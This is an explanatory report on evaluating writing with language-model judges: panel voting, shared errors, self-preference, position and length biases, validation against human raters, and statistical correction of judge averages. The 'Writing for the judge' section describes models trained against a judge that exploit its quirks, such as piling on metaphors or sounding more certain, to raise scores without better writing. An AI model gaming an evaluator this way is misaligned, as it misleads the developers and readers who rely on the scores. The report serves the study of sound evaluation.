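Real model judges also seem to have biases in the same direction, as Mukherjee and colleagues' averages showed. The three models in Ismayilzada and colleagues' study all preferred AI stories, so a vote among them would probably have produced the same preference.

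Human panels are less prone to this. Kohli estimates that ten people's labels on the inference questions were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The comparison favors people because the correct label was defined as the one most people chose. But a taste criterion is defined the same way when the target is what most readers like, so readers have a real advantage over models there.

### Judges that repeat each other's errors

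Judges with very different designs can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. All the judges applied the same rubrics to student essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

From each of seven sets of texts, the researchers took the 12 errors that one decision model, Jev, was most confident about. Three language models judged the same 84 cases, and 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%.

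Some of these errors may be reasonable opinions. On the sets with several raters per text, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on cases where the raters had disagreed. The judges may also have lacked conventions that the raters knew but the rubric omitted. Of the essay ratings people gave, 36% were at one of the top two levels, compared with no more than about 4% for Jev and each of the three language models. A brand guide could easily have the same problem. If Fernhill's editors all know that "warm" allows one joke but the guide omits this, three models given the guide may all reject the joke.

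The judges' median verdict was not significantly more accurate than the best single judge's in any setup the researchers tried. One encouraging exception to the shared errors was a version of the Decider that scores texts on a scale. It was about as accurate on the essays as the human raters, although the researchers couldn't explain why.

A different voting rule can sometimes correct a shared bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four model judges assessed whether medical answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, and all four were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. When two votes out of four were enough to pass an answer, the panel's kappa with that clinician was 0.30. Requiring all four votes raised it to 0.56, about the same as the best single judge's 0.55. These figures are very uncertain because there were only 50 items. The stricter rule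 helped only because the judges were too lenient, and the clinician's ratings were needed to discover that.

### How the choice of judges changes the winner

A panel's verdict also depends on which models are in it. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had open models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answer 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers, but some judged answers by other models from their family.

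The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Gemma's answers won an above-average 54% of the support from the Gemma judge but a below-average 46% from the other three. All four families got more support from their own judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have been misleading, because Qwen's answers were strong and every judge tended to favor them.

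A balanced panel, with one judge from each family, gives all four families this advantage. When the panel had a judge from only one of the two competitors' families, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the balanced panel's. Removing one family's judge from the balanced panel changed between 2% and 13% of outcomes.

Favouritism probably doesn't account for all of these changes. The judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the researchers counted each reversal as a tie, so a small change to the panel could easily have changed a close result. The models are also old and fairly small. It still seems sensible to keep one competitor's family from dominating the panel, and to check whether the winner changes when a judge is removed. Even a balanced panel can't treat a human copywriter the same way as the competing models, because no judge belongs to the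 copywriter's family.

### A panel that grades short stories

Lech Mazur's creative writing benchmark has used a panel of models as judges. In the original version, as described in Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing*, each model being tested wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Each story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. Seven language models graded every story on 16 questions about its plot, characters, originality and use of the assigned elements. A model's result was its average grade from 0 to 10.

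A panel works for some of the grading questions, such as whether a story includes the assigned object. If the object is missing, most of the graders should detect that, and they can outvote one that doesn't. A panel is less suited to questions about originality and atmosphere, because no readers' verdicts enter the result. If all seven graders give high scores to the same kind of atmosphere, the average rewards it whether or not readers like it.

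The benchmark later dropped the grades. Evaluator models now compare two stories that use the same required elements, and a statistical model turns their verdicts into a rating for each writer. This avoids the problem of one grader's 7 being another's 8, but it makes the ratings relative, with an average of zero. Suppose three models have ratings of 2, 0 and −2. If the weakest is removed, the other two ratings become 1 and −1, even though the stories are the same.

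That is why Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, stopped updating its copy after the August 2025 results, which covered 50 models. Its overall index of AI capabilities requires scores on a fixed scale, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether a change in a relative rating came from better writing or different competitors. The decision was about the scale and doesn't mean the comparisons are worse than the grades.

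Neither method tests whether the judges share a taste. The newer version estimates its uncertainty partly by recalculating the ratings with different samples of judges, which shows how much the result depends on one eccentric judge. But if all the judges overrate the same kind of prose, every sample will too, and the ratings will look more certain than they should.

### When a panel is worth its cost

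Panels are most useful when judges make different mistakes about something that can be checked. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 voted on individual assertions, and taking the majority vote reduced the effect of any one model being unusually strict. Removing each judge in turn left more ties and showed that none of the three was redundant. This shows that the judges differed, but not that the majority was right.

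A panel is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows which judge is best, as Kohli's comparison with the average judge suggests. It needn't be large. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of up to five judges on sentiment and toxicity, and found that each added judge reduced bias but the second helped most. Bias fell further when the judges differed in other settings as well as in the underlying model. At the correlation Kohli measured on MNLI, two judges are worth 1.4 votes and three are worth 1.7, so a third judge adds about a quarter of a vote and raises the cost by half.

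Disagreement within a panel can also show which outputs people should review. Fernhill could have three models check whether each email accepts the blame for a delay, and send an editor only the emails on which they disagree. The same arrangement would be risky for "warm but not chummy". If all three models judge the joke about the empty hole acceptable, no editor will see the email. For that criterion, Fernhill would do better with one judge tested against its editors' decisions than with three untested judges.

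## When is a judge's bias a defect, and when is it wanted?

A panel of judges can't remove a bias they all share by voting, but some biases are worth keeping. A bias is a systematic departure from a target, so the target has to be defined before anyone can identify a bias. The same tendency can be an error for one purpose and correct for another.

### A judge that likes plain sentences

Suppose a publisher has a model judge that favours short, plain sentences. The publisher first uses it to check letters to bookshops, because the house style for letters calls for short sentences and everyday words. Then an editor borrows the same judge to rank the openings of novels for a general readership. Here are two of them:

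> Ada closed the shop at six. It was raining. She walked home by the canal.

> Ada closed the shop at six and, since nobody was expecting her, took the long way home by the canal, though it was raining and she had lent her umbrella to a customer who would never bring it back.

The judge picks the first, which would be the correct choice under the house style for letters. Some readers of novels might prefer the second, because it shows that Ada is alone and a little too generous. Others will like the first because it leaves more unsaid. The judge may be right about what novel readers prefer, but sentence length is a poor guide to which novel they would keep reading.

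The size of the bias also depends on the target. One way to measure it is

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks the plainer text − share in which the target does.

Suppose the judge picks the plainer text in 90% of pairs. The house style always favours the plainer letter, so the judge's bias on letters is −10 points, meaning it picks the plainer letter too rarely. If readers prefer the plainer novel opening in 55% of pairs, the judge's bias on novel openings is +35 points. A judge with zero bias can still be inaccurate, because it may pick the plainer opening as often as readers do but in the wrong pairs.

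### Position, length and ornament

Published tests of bias often assume a target without naming it. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that differed in only one respect, such as length or formatting. The correct verdict was always a tie, so any consistent preference counted as bias. That makes sense if the target depends only on content, but under the publisher's house style, a tie between a short letter and a padded one would be a mistake.

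The table shows how far each judge leaned towards longer answers and towards answers formatted with headings and bullet points instead of plain prose. A score of +1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer, and −1 means it never did.

| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
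| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik also tested position bias, using pairs of identical answers. This bias is a defect whatever the target, because the order of two texts isn't a property of either text. The judges' preference for one position was at most 0.04, which Soumik calls negligible. But a judge can easily declare a tie between identical answers. Order is more likely to matter when the answers differ and the choice is close.

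*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* used such pairs and found that the small Qwen3-1.7B reversed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, still reversed 14.7%. Among the study's eight judges, the more accurate ones reversed fewer verdicts. Even with a strong judge, it is worth judging each pair in both orders, or at least shuffling the order.

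The evidence on length is mixed. In Soumik's test, three of the five judges clearly preferred answers that had been padded to nearly three times their original length. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers, but this could be due to chance, since there were only 50 pairs. Norman and colleagues used a different measure on MT-Bench and found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, but warned against assuming that this would hold for other tasks or rubrics. Each of Soumik's five judges also chose complete answers over truncated ones at least 88% of the time, so they take some account of what the extra words say.

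Whether a judge should favour length depends on the reader. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes needs one line, while someone learning to prune an apple tree may want two pages. The preference for length also varies across Cao and colleagues' datasets, with the more verbose answer usually winning in one and usually losing in another.

Ornament includes imagery, elaborate vocabulary and, in chatbot answers, formatting. When two responses in Cao and colleagues' data differed clearly in vividness, the more vivid one was preferred about 64% of the time. The figure for linguistic complexity was 63%. The responses are mostly chatbot answers, so these figures are weak evidence about novels. EQ-Bench's grader also favored ornament when it chose the overwritten college story, which would have been the correct choice for a magazine whose readers love metaphors.

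To find out whether formatting made the answers easier to read, Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are too few to show what readers generally prefer, but the most extreme judges clearly chose very differently from these two.

GPT-4o was the exception, choosing the formatted version 53% of the time. It did worse in another test. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) reports that GPT-4o changed its choice 39.4% of the time after researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. The results may differ because a list can make an answer look more complete as well as tidier. A judge that is neutral in one formatting test may therefore not be neutral in another.

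### Leniency

A lenient judge gives higher scores, or passes more texts, than its target would. Leniency is harmless if the judge only ranks drafts and adds the same amount to every score. It is a defect when scores cluster at the top of the scale, as with the judge that gave every AI story 5 out of 5, or when the score decides whether a text goes out.

A judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate when bad texts are rare, as in Amazon's test of search ads. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that a majority vote among several judges helped only slightly with this problem. A "minority veto", which treats an output as suspect if even a few judges flag it, worked much better.

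A company might reasonably want a lenient judge for drafts that an editor will read anyway, and a strict one for emails that go straight to customers. But a judge's leniency can also change unintentionally. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) gave judges either one rule or a larger set that included it. In one case, a chatbot had encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a 10-year-old without suggesting a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule about regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violations when it checked the full set.

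Nearly all the inconsistencies went in this direction, and they became more common as the set of rules grew. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but clearer rules and further training did. A company that gives a judge its whole brand guide at once may therefore find it more lenient than when it was tested on one rule at a time.

A prompt's wording can also make a judge too strict. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 99.6% of the time with a basic prompt and 83.5% with a long one. All 41 of its errors with the long prompt came from being too strict.

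### Does a judge favour its own writing?

Self-preference is harder to identify than the other biases, because a model that picks its own text may be picking the better one. In a comment on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, an early report of the effect, a reader offered another explanation that doesn't involve favoritism. To grade an answer, a judge has to work out its own answer. Two runs of the same model tend to reach the same answer, so the judge will tend to mark its own model's answer correct, as a person grading their own exam a week later probably would.

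In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bias from quality by comparing only texts of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer the same 100 requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. They treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

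Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. For a baseline, they had the model compare pairs of other models' answers, named one answer in each pair the target, and counted how often the model chose the target both times. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates. The table shows five of the 20 models.

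| Model | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Llama 3.2 3B counts as neutral only because it almost never chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was reversed. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. When the researchers had the most biased models pick the better answer on each of the five qualities, and counted the answer that won on most of them as the winner, the measured bias fell by 31.5% on average.

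Subtracting the baseline does not remove a judge's general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Suppose a judge always picks the shorter answer and also writes the shortest answers. It will choose its own answer 100% of the time. When it compares two other models' answers, the shorter one will be the target only half the time, so the baseline is 50%. Under their formula, the judge gets a self-preference score of +50 points, although it chooses only by length. If it wrote the longest answers, it would score −50.

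The study therefore shows that most models lean towards or away from text like their own, but not that having written the text is the cause. Claude's negative score may mean only that it writes in a style it doesn't favour as a judge. The answers may also have differed in quality. Three experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, and on these deliberately difficult cases they agreed with the automatic method 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

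In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is better than the competitor's and illegitimate when it is worse. But a judge may vote for its own worse answer because it can't tell which is better. To check for this, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the competitor's. If the judge was just as likely to vote for that one, its original mistake had nothing to do with who wrote the answer.

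In repeats of four earlier experiments, this kind of uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results were no longer statistically significant. The remaining self-preference was larger for some of the stronger models. On one set of chatbot requests, Qwen2.5-3B gave its own worse answers an average of 41.4% of its vote, slightly less than it gave other models' bad answers. Qwen2.5-32B gave its own worse answers only 22.3%, but that was 11.9 points more than it gave other models' bad answers.

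On that set, three other models decided which answer was worse, which isn't good enough for a taste criterion. The publisher could use the same method with its readers' verdicts. It would collect pairs in which readers rejected the judge's own text and see how often the judge chose that text anyway. Then it would do the same with rejected texts by other models. If the judge chose its own rejected texts more often than the other models', the difference would reflect a preference that these readers don't share. Without readers' verdicts, the publisher can't tell whether the judge is favouring its own style or correctly preferring better text.

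*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges ranked their own model's medical answers higher than other judges did. No doctors had ranked the answers, so, as the study acknowledges, some may have deserved the higher ranking.

Even with readers' verdicts, the surplus might come from the text's style rather than its authorship. For the publisher, the judge is wrong in both cases. But a judge's preference for its own style can be useful, for example when a company's customers already talk to a chatbot that runs on the same model and the company wants its emails to sound like the chatbot.

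### A judge's character

Developers now train models to have a particular character, such as a curious or cautious one. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models with different trained characters score the same stories and found that the judge's character shifted the scores. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. Judges from the same family as the model that wrote a story were no better than other judges at recognising that model's character.

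Garg's result suggests that a publisher should worry less about whether a judge favors text from related models than about what the judge's character leads it to reward. A judge with a cheerful character might mark down a bleak novel by any author. Choosing a judge from a different family wouldn't necessarily help, because the new judge would also have a character. Developers also choose a model's character with chatbot users in mind, and a novel's readers may want something else.

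### Finding out what a judge responds to

A publisher can test its judge by changing one thing in a text and seeing whether the verdict changes. Most bias tests make a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge must also change its verdict when something important changes. Otherwise, a judge that gave every text the same score would pass.

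They tested both halves on scientific claims, where the judge had to decide whether a sentence claimed more than the evidence supported. Some edits, such as changing the formatting or making the sentence more formal, did not affect the correct answer. Others made the claim too strong, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves", or too broad, by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins. Three people labelled the edits without knowing their intended effects, and the researchers used only the edits whose intended effect the majority confirmed.

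Seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't matter, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should. Their verdicts changed more often when an edit made a claim broader than when it made one stronger. Removing a cautious word such as "may" changed the verdict only 21% of the time. These judges were mostly small, cheap models, and the researchers set the passing scores so that each judge would be stable on at least 90% of the harmless edits. Some edits may have moved a judge's score, but not far enough to change the verdict. Still, a company that had tested only for stability would have greatly overestimated these judges.

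The criterion determines which edits should change a judge's score. Making a sentence more formal doesn't affect whether the evidence supports it, but it should affect a verdict on tone. Fernhill could take an email that its editors like and make several copies, each with one change. Moving the delivery from Thursday to Friday should not change the warmth score, but deleting "We're sorry" should lower it. For a change to the joke about the empty hole, the editors would have to say whether the score should rise or fall.

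### Why a company might want a biased judge

The publisher benefits from using a judge with a strong bias towards plain sentences for its letters. Human editors get tired and disagree about how long is too long, and each new editor brings different habits. A judge can apply nearly the same standard to the first letter and the thousandth. The publisher can write the standard down, let its staff read it and run the judge on old letters to see which ones it would reject. A writer who disagrees can then challenge the written standard.

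Here the target is the written standard, which doesn't have to match anyone's taste exactly. Much of the reason for having one is consistency. Few readers care whether a newspaper prints "per cent" or "percent", but many would notice if it kept switching between them.

However, the judge may not apply the written standard. If the prompt asks for clarity and the judge rewards headings, the publisher has a rule about headings that nobody wrote or can inspect. A judge can also follow written rules too literally. *Not all judges are equal* describes guidelines that told a judge to look for false claims about a topic, so an answer that made no claims about the topic could pass, whatever else was wrong with it. Another rule would fix that case, but no guide can cover every case.

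The standard may also change when the model does. A publisher that replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4 would have gone from a judge clearly biased towards padding to one that was, if anything, slightly biased against it, even with the same prompt. The publisher can guard against this by testing each new model on a set of letters with known verdicts before switching.

For novels, the most serious objection is that a consistent bias may narrow what people write. If the plain-style judge screens submissions, authors who write long sentences will keep getting rejected, and some will stop submitting or change how they write. After a few years the publisher may have hardly any novels with long sentences to sell, and it would then lack the sales figures to show that readers would have liked them.

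### Writing for the judge

A small bias can become a large one when writers or models work to raise a judge's score. Suppose a judge scores each story on its quality and adds 0.1 points for every metaphor:

score = quality + 0.1 × number of metaphors.

Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for each metaphor. Ordinary drafts might differ by several points in quality but by only three or four metaphors, so the bias is worth at most 0.4 points and rarely changes the winner. If a developer trains a model to score higher with this judge, however, the model can learn to add metaphors more easily than it can learn to write better plots and characters. Adding 20 metaphors raises its score by two points, even though readers will probably tire of so many. The model ends up with a mannerism that was barely noticeable in its original drafts.

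The developer can't predict this from the judge's record on ordinary drafts. The judge may have agreed very well with readers on stories with three to seven metaphors, but the trained model writes stories with 25, and nobody has compared the judge with readers on those. The developer has to show readers the new stories to find out whether they still agree with the judge. A human writer who checks every draft against the judge can pick up the same habit, though a writer who dislikes the result can ignore the score.

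Simply selecting texts with a judge can have a similar effect. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an untrained judge scored 29% of worthless critiques by models at least 0.9 out of 1, but only 10% of equally worthless critiques by people. Judge models had filtered the models' critiques before they entered the dataset, so the worthless ones that remained were partly those that judges tend to overrate. The untrained judge may also have mistaken the models' fluent, confident style for quality. After training, the judge scored none of the models' worthless critiques that high.

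Optimisation can also exploit what a judge fails to notice. Removing a cautious word usually did not change the verdicts of the judges that Chen and colleagues tested. If such a judge also favoured confident writing even slightly, a model trained against it could raise its score by sounding more certain and would seldom be penalised for claiming too much.

### People's votes have biases too

The same objections apply to human votes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed people as well as model judges. Surge AI made a similar complaint about quick votes on Chatbot Arena. A reward model trained on such votes can learn these biases, and a chatbot trained against that reward model can exaggerate them.

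Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features of the answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting, matched 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. They suggest that people's preference on this task may largely be a preference for length, but they don't treat this as established. The stronger models in MT-Bench may also have written longer, tidier answers, in which case people could have voted for the content and still matched the program. Either way, a judge could match about two-thirds of these votes without assessing whether the answers are good.

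Correcting a bias in the labels can create the opposite bias. RewardBench was designed to stop judges from scoring well by choosing the longer answer, but Chen and colleagues found that the shorter answer is now correct 59.7% of the time.

Whether a bias in human votes is an error also depends on the target. Someone who voted for an answer because of its references would probably take the vote back if they learned the references were fake, so that vote is poor evidence of what the person wants. A quick vote for clear headings may be excellent evidence about a help page, because customers will also skim it in a few seconds. A quick vote is much weaker evidence about a novel, which takes hours to read. A publisher would do better to pay fewer people to read several chapters each.

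## How many human judgements are still needed?

A company that uses a model judge still needs human verdicts to test whether the judge can replace a human rater and to correct the averages it produces. A few hundred verdicts are often enough to test a judge on one criterion. Combining the judge's verdicts with human ones can give estimates as precise as those from a larger human sample, but the gain is surprisingly small unless the judge agrees with people very often.

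### Comparing the judge with each rater in turn

A 75% agreement rate with people doesn't show whether a model judge is good enough, because no threshold suits every task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes checking whether the judge predicts the verdicts of a group of human raters about as well as a member of the group does. The test requires at least three raters, who usually need to label the same 50 to 100 items.

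Suppose three of Fernhill's editors each choose the better email in 100 pairs. The test leaves out one editor, Maya, and uses the other two as the standard. For each pair, it counts how many of those two agreed with Maya and how many agreed with the judge. Suppose the judge agrees with more of them on 20 pairs, Maya agrees with more on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as Maya on 75% of pairs, and Maya is at least as good as the judge on 80%.

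Because a judge is much cheaper than an editor, the test allows it to be somewhat worse. Calderon and colleagues subtract a penalty, ε, from the human figure. They recommend 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With a penalty of 0.2, Maya's 80% becomes 60%, which is below the judge's 75%. A t-test then checks whether that could be due to chance:

t = (0.05 − 0.20) / 0.067 = −2.2

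Here 0.05 is Maya's lead over the judge and 0.067 is its standard error. If the judge were really 20 points worse than Maya, a result this good would occur about 1.4% of the time, so the judge wins this comparison. The researchers repeat the test, leaving out each editor in turn, and correct for multiple tests. A judge passes if it wins against at least half the raters, which means two of three editors.

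The choice of penalty can decide the result. With a penalty of 0.1, the judge in this example would lose to Maya (t = −0.7). When Calderon and colleagues varied the penalty for four models, nearly all failed on every dataset when it was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. A judge that passes is therefore good enough given what it saves, but it may still be worse than a person.

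With the recommended penalties and simple prompts, at least one of six models passed on eight of the ten datasets. None passed on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 had agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other. This may be partly because there was too little data, as each expert labelled only about 82 items and only about two experts labelled each item.

Results also varied between criteria within a dataset. When judging chatbots' emotional support for queer teenagers, all six models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria. Those four often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of the context.

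A judge can also pass just because it and the human raters give most items the same score. Experts gave 89% of news summaries the top score for consistency with the article, and the small model Mistral 7B passed on that criterion, apparently because it also gave mostly top scores. Fernhill would have the same problem if its editors approved nearly every email. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer verdicts more weight.

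Even if a judge passes the test fairly, that only justifies replacing one rater. If Fernhill currently decides by a majority vote of three editors, a judge as good as one editor will probably do worse than the vote.

### When every item has different raters

Few customers would agree to compare 100 pairs of emails. A company could more easily get a few judgements from each of many customers, but the original test can't use them because it requires the same people to label every item. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement.

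A program draws three human verdicts on each item and calculates their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times with different random selections of items and verdicts. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if people's alpha is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha with the judge included must stay above 0.34.

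In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were better than the human raters, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of judges that were worse. With three verdicts per item, 100 items require 300 human judgements. The simulated raters chose among four labels. Omar and colleagues found that tasks with only two labels, such as choosing between two emails, need more items.

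They also tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, the judge passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, it passed in 95 (47%), though choosing the method on the same data inflates this figure. The result depended mainly on the dataset. All 11 text models passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion, where adding the judge's verdict lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.18 even in the best case.

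For many taste criteria, people may agree too little for the test to be informative. The more people disagree, the more extra disagreement the test allows, and once their alpha falls below 0.1, even a judge that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which corresponds to about 60% agreement on balanced pairs. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below 0.2. A company in this position could ask a clearer question or recruit raters who resemble its readers. If agreement stays low, the raters may have no shared preference for a judge to predict.

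A judge can also pass by matching only the majority's judgements. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all the raters. Only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also passed in each of 13 demographic groups. A magazine whose readers are split between those who love ornate prose and those who love plain prose should likewise test its judge on each group separately.

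### When two answers are both reasonable

Both tests assume that a rater's answer shows what the rater thinks. But an editor asked whether an email is chummy may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can arise with a single rater. Forcing the rater to pick one answer hides this indeterminacy and can lead a company to choose the wrong judge.

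Suppose Fernhill's editors label 100 emails. The answer is clear for 70 of them. For the other 30 the editors would accept either answer, but say "no" when they have to choose. Fernhill is considering two judges:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| The 70 clear emails | All correct | 60 correct |
| The other 30, if it must choose | "Yes" | "No" |
| The other 30, if it can give every reasonable answer | "Yes" and "no" | "No" only |
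| Agreement with the editors' forced answers | 70% | 90% |
| Agreement with all the answers the editors accept | 100% | 60% |

Judge B does better with forced answers. But if Fernhill wants an editor to check every email that someone could reasonably find chummy, judge A is far better, because judge B would miss all 30 doubtful ones.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges chosen using forced answers performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using the researchers' method, which takes every reasonable answer into account. The existing datasets didn't record which answers people would have accepted, so the researchers had to assume various rates at which people who gave one answer would also have accepted the other. The experiments therefore show how much forced answers can worsen the choice of judge, but not how often this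 happens.

The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "maybe" or "tie" and tell raters exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, raters can select every answer they find reasonable, although this takes more effort. A company that already has forced answers can correct them. It collects both a forced answer and all reasonable answers for a small sample of items, then uses the sample to estimate how raters choose when forced to pick one and adjusts the rest of the data. Guerdan and colleagues tested this with simulated data about which answers people would accept. With a sample of 100 items, it worked almost as well as having every reasonable answer for every item.

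### Correcting a judge's average

A company comparing two writing systems needs an accurate average for each, and a judge can help with that even if it often gets individual texts wrong. But relying on the judge's uncorrected average is risky. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can overstate one system's success rate by 10 points and understate another's by 10. In the worst case, it could rank two systems in the wrong order when the true gap between them is almost 20 points.

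A method called prediction-powered inference corrects the average with a small sample of human verdicts. Suppose a judge prefers system A's emails to system B's in 64% of 2,000 pairs. On 200 other pairs, the judge prefers A in 61% and people prefer A in 52%. The judge overrated A by 9 points on those 200 pairs, so the corrected figure is

64% − (61% − 52%) = 55%.

The correction works even if nobody knows why the judge overrates A. But the 200 pairs have to be a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the 2,000, so Fernhill couldn't use human verdicts on apologies for late trees to correct the judge's verdicts on product announcements. It would also need new human verdicts for each new system, because the judge might overrate some systems more than others. And the correction applies only to the average, so Fernhill can't use it to choose between two particular emails.

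The corrected 55% isn't always a better estimate than the 52% from people alone, because the judge's verdicts add random error of their own. Suppose people and the judge each prefer A about half the time, and let a be the share of pairs on which they agree. With these sample sizes, the corrected figure is more precise than the human one only if a is above 77.5%. The remedy is to apply only part of the correction:

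estimate = 52% + λ × (64% − 61%)

Setting λ to 1 applies the full correction and gives an estimate of 55%, while setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For balanced verdicts, this correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which the judge and people agree. The best λ here is (2a − 1) / (1 + 200/2000), or (2a − 1) / 1.1. At 70% agreement, λ is 0.36 and the estimate is 53.1%; at 90%, they are 0.73 and 54.2%.

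With the best λ, the variance (the square of the standard error) is the variance of the human sample alone multiplied by

1 − (2a − 1)² × 2000/2200.

At 70% agreement this comes to 0.855, so 200 human labels are equivalent to 200 / 0.855, or about 234. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of agreement.

| Agreement between judge and people | What 200 human labels are worth with 2,000 judge verdicts | With unlimited judge verdicts |
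|---|---|---|
| 60% | 208 | 208 |
| 70% | 234 | 238 |
| 80% | 297 | 313 |
| 90% | 478 | 556 |

Collecting more of the judge's verdicts hardly helps, because the human sample limits how well anyone can measure the judge's bias. The judges that Chen and colleagues tested on creative writing agreed with people about 58% of the time. At that rate, 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts would be about as informative as 205 human labels alone.

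*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) makes the correction differently, by including in the estimate how often the judge passes good answers and how often it passes bad ones.

### Why a judge can rarely do better than halve the work

Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no better than the system it evaluates can at most halve the number of human labels needed. The theorem has four conditions:

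- Each verdict has two possible values, such as "approve" and "reject".
- The items are a random sample.
- The method of estimation is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds.

The last condition is the theorem's definition of "no better". If Fernhill's editors approve 90% of a system's emails, the theorem covers any judge that agrees with them on between 50% and 90% of those emails. High agreement alone doesn't guarantee that fewer human labels are needed, since a judge that approved every email would reach 90% agreement without reducing the number at all. The most useful judge with 90% agreement would reject all ten bad emails in every hundred, along with ten good ones. With its verdicts, 200 human labels would be at most as useful as 360 without them.

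The theorem often doesn't apply when the two systems being compared are well matched. If system A wins 52% of pairs, a judge that agrees with people on 70% of pairs already exceeds the limit in the last condition. This is why 90% agreement more than doubles the value of the labels in the table. But even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, doubling the labels' value takes about 85% agreement, which judges seldom reach on criteria of taste.

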